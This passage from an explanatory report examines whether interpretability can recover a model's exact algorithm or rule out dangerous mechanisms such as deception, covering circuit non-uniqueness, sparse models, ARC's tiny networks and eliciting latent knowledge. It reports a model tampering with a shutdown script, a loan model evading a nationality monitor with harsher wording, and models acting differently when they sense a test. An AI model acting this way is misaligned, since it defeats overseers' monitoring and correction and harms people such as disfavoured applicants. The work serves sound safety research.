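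The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference, such as that between copying and remembering, but not that they would distinguish two similar algorithms, such as the clock and the pizza. In the Pythia models, the tests had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each component as a whole, so they could have missed differences inside one.

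The circuits were also not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They repeated the main tests on a grammar task, choosing between "is" and "are", and got similar results. For these two narrow tasks, then, the alternative circuits seem to differ mostly in where they are in the network.

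### One circuit with several mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible, because one circuit may combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right answer it preserved, where 1 matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet the search on the mixed data returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks.

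A model may use separate mechanisms even within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer may mean only that one mechanism includes the other, so the 7 pairs with no transfer are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

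The model may run different algorithms on different inputs. A complete explanation includes all of them, because they are not rival explanations of the same computation. If an auditor's prompts rarely trigger one of the algorithms, a circuit can leave it out and still score well on average.

A circuit that keeps reappearing may also reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the components, those that recurred across a task's examples typically made up 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit under one search method. But disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit. When they treated single neurons as the components, a task depended much more on its own circuit than on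 other tasks' circuits, but recurring neurons typically made up only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit.

The search method also mattered. At the coarser level, the circuits two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent, while the circuits one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. An auditor who reports a "deception circuit" would therefore have to show that the circuit isn't general-purpose and that another method would not have selected different parts.

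### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by showing that a chosen group of neurons changes a model's answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary. A group of twelve neurons has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

The test questions required two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then answer Scar. Yavuz ran three small language models on the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied the values of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while copying 12 random neurons did so in none.

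The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on its own. Finding that one group controls an answer therefore doesn't rule out that another group controls it too. The experiment doesn't show whether the two subsets contribute to different algorithms.

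Alternative subsets were more common when the model was less confident, scoring the right answer only slightly above the intermediate one. They appeared in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Yavuz presents this link as exploratory, having chosen the line between the two groups after seeing the results from one model. The two groups also involved different questions. The study covers at most 11 questions per model and tests only subsets of the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, so other neurons might provide further alternatives.

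### Is a useful explanation good enough for an audit?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a strong version of this view, that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic, and attributes it to Nanda and colleagues.

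This reply has already come up in a dispute about interchange tests. Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping internal states can activate normally dormant pathways, so an explanation can pass the test while misrepresenting how the network works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the explanations can still be used to predict and control the network.

Many purposes don't require a unique explanation. A developer can switch off a model's refusals using the direction that controls them, without knowing whether another explanation fits equally well. An audit can support the claim that this intervention works on a stated range of prompts by testing it on a good sample of them.

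But an explanation can be useful in this way and still be wrong about what the model computes. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave a small model ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27 per cent on these questions and by 24 per cent on ten new ones, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular capital. An auditor who saw only the results of zeroing might conclude, without good evidence, that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of each capital.

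Prediction is also a weaker standard than it seems, because an audit is mostly about untested inputs. Suppose two explanations of a model's refusals fit every test. One is that the model recognises harmful requests, and the other is that it recognises the wording such requests usually have. Both may lead to the same method for switching refusals off, but they predict different responses to a harmful request in unusual wording, which is the case the auditor cares about. *Causality is Key* argues more generally that success on a substitute task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real target.

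Adding unusual wordings to the tests, as a pragmatist might recommend, is a good idea, but the auditor has to think of the rival explanation before choosing the prompts that would expose it. A pragmatist who recommends this also concedes that some rivals must be eliminated, and adding prompts may not eliminate them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Control has a similar weakness if several groups of neurons can produce the same behavior. Suppose an auditor finds a group that makes a model give dangerous advice, disables it, and sees the advice stop. In Yavuz's experiments, a second group could often produce the same change as the first. If that were true here, further training or an unusual prompt might activate the second group. The explanation would have let the auditor stop the advice in the test without showing that the capability was gone.

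An auditor does not have to eliminate every rival explanation if all the surviving ones agree on the point that matters for safety. Disagreement only about where a computation takes place does not weaken a claim about what the model computes, but it does weaken a claim that someone has removed that computation.

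## What does recovering the exact algorithm cost, and what does it add?

To recover a model's exact algorithm, an auditor must find the components behind a behaviour, interpret what each one does, and rule out rival explanations until only one is left.

A circuit can be easier to find when a network has several that work. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, so a search that needs only one has many chances to succeed. Interpreting that circuit takes about as long as it would if it were the only one, but the auditor then has the extra work of showing that the other explanations are wrong.

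The main obstacle is that the auditor needs experiments on which rival interpretations differ, and nobody can write out the list of rivals for a language model. The number of rivals matters less. The XOR network's circuits had about 45,500 valid interpretations, but 16 experiments would be enough if each eliminated half of those left. The formula from He and colleagues also implies that an exact claim needs more trials than a loose one, because even a rival that differs from the real mechanism in a single step would make it false. A looser claim, such as that a network never uses its second attention layer, is false only under rivals that use that layer.

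When a developer retrains the model, the auditor can reuse some of the work, including software. For example, Anthropic (2025) released a library for tracing the steps behind a model's output, and it works on several popular open-weight models. The auditor can also reuse good guesses about what to look for if networks share a pattern, such as the copying heads in the Pythia models. But the auditor has to locate the components again and repeat the experiments that distinguished between rival explanations.

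### Searching for circuits in the worst case

Even with better software, recovering the exact algorithm may still take a lot of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) classifies questions about circuits by how fast the computation needed to answer them grows with network size. Its proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of layers of simple units without attention.

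One basic question is whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's answer on one input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one is harder because a network of 100 units has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, subsets of units. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this question is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

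Such a circuit is local, meaning it accounts for one input. An auditor usually wants a global circuit, which matches the network on every input. Even checking a proposed global circuit is hard, because it might differ from the network on a single input, and a network that takes 100 on-off values has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs. Counting the circuits that pass this check is also hard, and an auditor who wants to know whether a circuit is the only one has to determine whether that count is one.

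Many of these questions stay hard even if the network has, for example, few layers, or if an approximate answer would do. It helps more to look for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's answer and contains at least one unit it cannot do without, though other units may be superfluous. To find one, an auditor can put the units in any order and consider deleting them in that order. If deleting all of them changes the answer, there must be a point at which one more deletion changes it, and the circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal. The auditor can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 runs for a million units. However, a different order can lead to a different circuit, so two auditors could follow the procedure correctly and report different results.

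A worst-case result doesn't show how hard it is to analyze the networks people train. Airlines and factories can solve large scheduling problems, which are NP-hard in general, because the cases they face have structure that makes them easier. Trained networks may have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues show how to convert some circuit questions into better-understood problems that have good approximate methods. An auditor can check a local circuit that such a method finds, but if the method finds no second circuit, that is little evidence that none exists. The results also don't cover the work of interpreting a circuit, which can pass every formal test without anyone understanding it.

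### How much have researchers recovered?

The furthest-reaching attempt on a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by Anthropic in October 2024. The model's neurons mostly respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that replaces the neurons with 30 million features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, tracing how the features influence each other on the way to the answer.

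The researchers roughly estimate that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They understood a much smaller share of the model, since even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of its mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain why it attends where it does.

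One successful case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. The model uses both the shortcut and the two-step reasoning, so better tests would not eliminate either one.

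Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models at OpenAI to be easier to read. During training they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

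For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it well with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

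Gao and colleagues also disabled each circuit and left the rest of the network running. Performance fell sharply, which is evidence against a separate backup circuit that could do the task alone. But they sometimes merged units that seemed redundant, and they warn that this can hide a unit's second role. They also think full confidence in their circuits would require causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps internal states wherever the swap should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

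The team interpreted circuits for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took roughly one researcher-day. Amodei, whose essay comes up below, expects a language model to contain millions of circuits. At that rate, with 250 working days a year, interpreting a million circuits would take 4,000 researcher-years. Automation could reduce that greatly, but circuits in a large model would probably take longer to interpret than these three.

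Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models.

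A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have a meaning individually, far more than in dense models. This could reduce the work of interpretation, but one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so researchers who had labelled the weights would still have to work out the circuits.

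### A model with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies models so small that complete understanding might be possible. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The family ARC has studied longest is trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully understood it.

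Under ARC's standard, an explanation must let researchers deduce an estimate of the model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For a 10-parameter model that compares two numbers, a handful of operations was enough to predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. ARC's estimate comes with no guarantee, whereas a compact proof gives a guaranteed bound on a model's accuracy.

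For full understanding, ARC adds a test called surprise accounting. Each fact that the explanation takes from the weights without deriving it counts as surprise, measured in bits. A yes-or-no fact adds one bit. In the 10-parameter model, the explanation used the signs of the 10 weights and 4 comparisons of their size, for 14 bits. It also used 4 comparisons between coefficients, for 4 bits, and two near-equalities that held to within one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, for 22 bits, which brings the total to 40. ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model, and 40 seems to meet that standard.

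The explanation checks the possible cases almost one by one. In deeper models the number of cases grows exponentially, so for the 432-parameter model ARC looked for meaningful units instead. It worked out what 5 of the 16 units do. Most of those five track the largest number so far, leaving out some recent number. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that solves the task with 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But the hand-built network uses 22 units, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to them, so it didn't establish that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

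This standard does not require a unique explanation. ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter model that exploit different approximate symmetries and use different amounts of computation. Both can be good explanations if they predict the model's accuracy well. An auditor who cares only about the failure rate could accept either.

ARC also wants methods that still work after a model is retrained. It published five more networks with the same architecture as its 432-parameter model, trained from different starting weights, and says a good method should work on them too. ARC thinks one of them is probably similar to the original but has not analysed it. If a computer could apply a method to each new network, people would not have to repeat the analysis themselves. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching the accuracy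 of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

### Predicting failures

An exact algorithm should let an auditor predict what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, one sparse model from Gao and colleagues closes Python lists with either one bracket or two. It marks every open bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

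Suppose, using invented numbers, that each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens (words or pieces of words) averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. The researchers correctly predicted both this kind of failure and its opposite, in which a stray open bracket in an earlier comment makes the model close a flat list twice.

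A rival explanation, that the model keeps a true count of open brackets, would fit short lists equally well but predict no failure on long ones. If the researchers had been unable to rule out either explanation, they could not have safely relied on either prediction. But they would have known that a long list could distinguish the two explanations, and they could have tested the model on one.

The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so the sparse circuit helped predict the behavior of models whose algorithms nobody had recovered. This doesn't show that the dense models average their brackets, since other algorithms might also fail on long lists.

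### Finding hazards that nobody listed

An auditor who recovers a model's exact algorithm may notice a danger that nobody anticipated, whereas an auditor who tries to rule out a mechanism has to specify in advance what kind of mechanism it is.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break before the second line began. Suppressing these features or adding others at that point changed the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. This planning was harmless, but if a model planned something harmful in a similar way, an auditor might find it in a graph while looking for something else.

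This benefit holds up fairly well when several explanations remain possible. If one of them includes a hazard, the auditor has a reason to investigate, even if the others don't. Finding no hazard in one explanation is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the auditor hasn't checked the other explanations or the circuits that nobody examined. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or their features had failed to capture the plan.

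### Repairing a model

Someone who knows exactly how a model produces a bad behaviour might be able to change that mechanism and leave the rest alone. ARC's small models show what this could look like. After analysing the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5 per cent of the time, the researchers were able to build by hand a version that is right 99.99 per cent.

In language models, a repair can appear to work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which could mean that the edit had replaced the old fact or that it had added a new one strong enough to override it. Later work supported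 the second explanation, because the model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

Nanda thinks much research on making models forget has the same problem, because it suppresses knowledge without removing it. Someone with full control of a model can undo the suppression fairly easily. The difference between the two explanations is therefore critical if a developer wants to publish a model's weights without its knowledge of biological weapons.

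Uniqueness matters more for repairing a model than for predicting its behavior, because a repair also has to change every place where the mechanism runs, such as both routes to "Austin".

Steering a model is less demanding than recovering its exact algorithm. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. They changed the unit for quotation marks in a sparse model and used the bridges to transfer the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second attempt, on colons, had a weaker effect. These results show that bridges can transfer a useful intervention, but a dense model could respond this way without using the sparse model's algorithm.

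### The case for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether full understanding is worth the effort. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside with debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Looking inside the model is like using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly and may reveal that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks looking inside matters most when behaviour can't distinguish the possibilities, such as when a model might be scheming.

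His other main argument is about future systems, which he expects to look very different from current ones. Developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes a sentence with the right name, but their explanation involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it has to train special models to do so. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. He sees this as room for improvement, but an auditor who needs a result now has no explanation that meets the standard exact recovery implies.

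In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says he wants something like a brain scan for AI, which would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses users could exploit. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. On those figures, they had found about 3 per cent. He would bet on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

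That goal is less strict than exact recovery. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works, though a scan that catches most problems still misses some. Amodei says that progress is not all or nothing. ARC's goal is closer to the original ambition. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, calls the search for mechanistic explanations an "ambitious bet" on detecting and correcting misalignment.

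### The pragmatic reply

Nanda once hoped for full reverse engineering too, but by the time of his interview with Wiblin he thought the most ambitious version was probably unachievable. He saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems, and he doubted that any method could make people certain that a model isn't deceptive. He argues for combining several imperfect safeguards. On this view, a tool that finds deceptive models with medium reliability is already very useful.

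He also recommends starting with the simplest method and moving to a more complicated one only if it fails. His team applied this to a model that seemed to resist being shut down. While working on a set of maths problems, the model interfered with a shutdown script, even though the user had told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which described the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems or included a guess that the script was a puzzle to solve. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the interference stopped. They ended the project without examining the model's internals.

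The changed prompts are good evidence about that behaviour. They helped separate conflicting instructions from a drive for self-preservation as explanations, because a model with such a drive would be expected to keep resisting. An auditor didn't need the algorithm for this. But the method started from the model's written reasoning, which Nanda acknowledges does not always reflect what happens inside a model. In one study he worked on, models sometimes said yes both when asked whether one chemical element had a larger atomic number than another and when asked the reverse, and constructed an argument for each answer.

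A commenter on Gao's post takes the pragmatic case further, arguing that people can't fully understand a model because it contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Gao could answer that people only need to look up the details relevant to one question. The commenter replies that a perfect answer still requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. A good but imperfect answer might be possible, but even that is harder to get because other components can compensate when a researcher disables one. If the ambitious side settles for imperfect answers, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic side.

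This seems right about the difficulty of exact recovery. Hidden structure also makes exclusion harder, since it could contain the mechanism that an auditor wants to rule out. Deeper understanding may still be useful. Another commenter argues that pragmatic tools are limited, because developers who use a detector to decide how to train a model also reward changes that hide the problem from the detector. A better understanding of the mechanism could help them correct the cause. A third commenter adds that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test that pragmatic researchers devise.

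How much weight these warnings deserve depends on the model being audited. Reading a model's reasoning and varying its prompts took little effort and were enough to explain the shutdown case. These methods would be much less convincing for a model that hides its reasoning, and supporters of exact recovery expect their methods to be worth the effort there. But nobody has yet recovered the algorithms of a model capable of hiding its reasoning.

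The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The commenter who calls full understanding unattainable still wants people to work on most of the ambitious projects, partly because those projects may apply to very different future systems. Gao and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully explain a frontier model. They propose training a sparse model to match one only on a narrow set of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would cost far less, but the auditor would have to choose the prompts, and the sparse model could lack a mechanism that those prompts did not trigger.

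## How must a dangerous mechanism be defined before it can be ruled out?

Non-uniqueness also makes dangerous mechanisms harder to rule out, because networks can produce the same dangerous behaviour in many ways and an auditor's definition has to cover all of them.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the final decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.

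The model could do this by planning, as it writes, to hide the reason for its criticism, or it could simply have a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, with no part of the network tracking the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect a habit because the task was so narrow, but they say they would need to investigate further to know. Proving that the network does no such planning would not rule out the habit, which harms applicants just as much.

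### What counts as deception?

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler kinds of deception using a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and would play differently against an opponent who was sure to call.

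Only the poker player deceives strategically. A model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum, since it seems to carry out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because a model capable of it might work against the developer's tests, whereas developers can measure something like flattery and train it away. That focus makes sense for research on detectors, but an auditor who adopts the same definition has to tell readers that the audit's claim doesn't cover trained responses, even though one triggered by a name could do a lot of damage.

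Definitions that involve goals need the same care. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (Apollo Research, 2023) calls an AI deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. A commenter objected that this could include an AI that deceives no one about its goals, such as one that openly pursues profit at any cost and lies only to suppliers. Apollo had considered excluding such cases by requiring the AI to be deceptive about its misalignment, but thought that wording worse. A model can also have a hidden objective without being deceptively aligned. The loan model has something like one, because it favours certain nationalities without disclosing this, whether or not it plans to conceal it.

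### Defining the danger by behaviour

The simplest definitions refer only to what a model does. An auditor could call a model deceptive if it behaves worse when there are weaker signs that it is being evaluated. Smith and colleagues suggest this might be practical to measure by making those signs more or less obvious and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

A behavioural definition covers every implementation, whether it is a planner, a habit or a giant table of stored answers. But an auditor can only check behaviour on the prompts they try. According to Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, a developer who relies on such tests may deploy a model that is scheming, or may be unable to deploy one that isn't.

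*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes an example where an AI's behaviour on every case that people can check does not settle the important question. The AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans look good only because someone will tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

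The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault.
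- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let z be the predictor's internal state and v the footage and actions. The translator's answer is T(z) and the simulator's is H(v). In every training case the person who supplies the right answer has understood what happened, so

T(z) = H(v) = the correct answer.

The two reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If a thief later takes the diamond and makes the camera show an old picture of it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training cases made mistakes, training would favor the simulator, because it copies those mistakes and so has the lower loss.

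To trust the reporter, an auditor has to rule out the human simulator, which can take several forms too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. This reward seems to count against a plain simulator, which always gives the same answer for the same footage, even if the predictor's internal state differs. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person might think possible, given the footage, and describe that. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without revealing what that state represents. An auditor who had defined the danger as "the same footage always gets the same answer" would pass this reporter.

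In these thought experiments, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, though they accept that real models will be messier. They count a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible case in which it goes wrong, however unlikely. This standard is little help in estimating how often training would produce a human simulator, but it is the right one for claiming that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

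Looking inside can help with a simpler version of the problem, which Marks posed in 2024 and which Smith and colleagues compare to the search for deceptive thinking in models that behave normally. Two classifiers give the same answer on every available input:

C<sub>1</sub>(x) = C<sub>2</sub>(x) for all x in D.

Only one of the two models reaches its answers in the intended way. The auditor has to find out which one, without any labelled examples on which the models disagree.

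Marks and colleagues tried something close to this with a single classifier. They trained it to identify people's professions from texts in which profession and gender always went together, so it could learn either. They then examined the 67 features that most influenced its answers, 55 of which seemed to be about gender. On texts where profession and gender did not always go together, the classifier's answers matched gender 87 per cent of the time and profession 62 per cent. After the researchers switched off the 55 features, its accuracy for profession rose to 89 per cent.

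This worked because people can easily tell a feature for gender from a feature for profession. Marks doubts that it would work for the two reporters, since an auditor would have to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". He is more hopeful about tampered cameras, because a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show always has to depend on information about cameras, while one that reports on the diamond does not have to.

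### Defining the danger by an internal representation

Another option is to define deception by something the model represents. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as its input. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of internal values, and w and b are numbers that researchers fit to examples of honest and deceptive answers. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Unlike a test of outputs, a probe could catch a lie in a situation that nobody anticipated, as long as the model represents that lie in the same way as those in the examples.

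Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, question whether deception corresponds to a single variable in a model. Saying that a model is deceiving us describes the model in terms of beliefs and desires, while a probe reads a variable in its algorithm. In the easiest case, one variable corresponds to one state of mind, as with the direction that controls whether chat models refuse requests. But a model might represent the same fact in three slightly different ways and use a different one depending on how someone phrases a question. Deception might also consist of several simpler states, none deceptive in itself.

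In the hardest case, there is no variable to find. Angelou and Smith give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program "knows" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the search as a whole, not in any single fact about the algorithm. They compare the auditor's mistake of looking for a single variable to that of a visitor in a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

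Goals could work the same way. Smith and colleagues note that we can describe animals as maximising the number of their genes in later generations, although animals don't think about this. A model might similarly pursue a hidden objective through many separate habits, without representing the objective anywhere. In that case, even the best probe for the objective would find nothing.

### Checking every feature

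An auditor could check a list of every feature in the model instead of looking for one representation. Elhage and colleagues envisaged this approach, which researchers call enumerative safety. If the list were complete and none of the features were dangerous, the auditor could clear the model without reconstructing its algorithms.

The proposal depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. This is the claim that a model's entire computation consists of features represented as directions in its internal state, each with a single meaning that people can understand. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that models represent many concepts this way. That is enough to find some dangerous mechanisms but not to show that there are none, because one could be in a part of the computation that doesn't consist of such features.

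The chess program shows one way the strong hypothesis could fail. It could also fail if some variables have a clear job but no meaning that an auditor would recognise. For example, a payroll program uses a counter to go through the staff list one person at a time. The counter doesn't stand for anything about the staff, and its purpose is clear from the code that uses it but hard to tell from its values alone.

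Even if an auditor had a complete list of a model's meaningful features, checking them one at a time might not be enough. "This is a test" and "give the safe answer" are both harmless features, and a capable model may well have both. The danger comes from a connection that makes the second depend on the first. The 30 million features that Anthropic's researchers found in one model form about 450 trillion pairs, and some mechanisms would involve more than two features. An auditor therefore has to know both which features the model has and how it uses them.

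### Defining the danger by its causal role

A causal definition starts from that use. Angelou and Smith argue that strategic deception requires a model's actions to depend on its own beliefs about what others think and how they will react. For an audit, one could define the dangerous mechanism as any internal variable B that responds to signs of observation and changes what the model does. In symbols, the second condition is that for some input x,

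P(action | x, do(B = 1)) ≠ P(action | x, do(B = 0)),

where "do" means that the auditor sets the value of B instead of letting the model compute it.

To test this, an auditor could run a coding model on a task with clear signs of an evaluation, record the internal state that seems to represent being observed, and copy it into runs of the same task without those signs. Suppose the model sabotages the code in 30 of 100 runs with neither the signs nor the copied state, and in none of the runs with the copied state. The state would then have the causal role in the definition.

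This definition doesn't require the model to have a concept of deception or B to take any particular form. It excludes a model that recognises tests but behaves the same anyway, which a probe for "this is a test" would flag. But it includes harmless effects, such as more formal writing during an evaluation, unless the auditor states which changes in behaviour matter.

It also misses some dangers. The model that gives Alice wrong answers may have no belief about observers, and a model that sabotages every task doesn't need one. Backup mechanisms, like the three connections in GPT-2 that could compensate for one another, are another problem. If two parts of a network each carry the belief, changing one may have no effect, so the auditor would have to test every variable, and combination of variables, that could carry it.

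If no single variable holds the belief, the auditor can still change the evidence for it. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned only that whining opens the door. Auditors can vary the prompt in the same way, but one change in wording may alter several of the model's beliefs.

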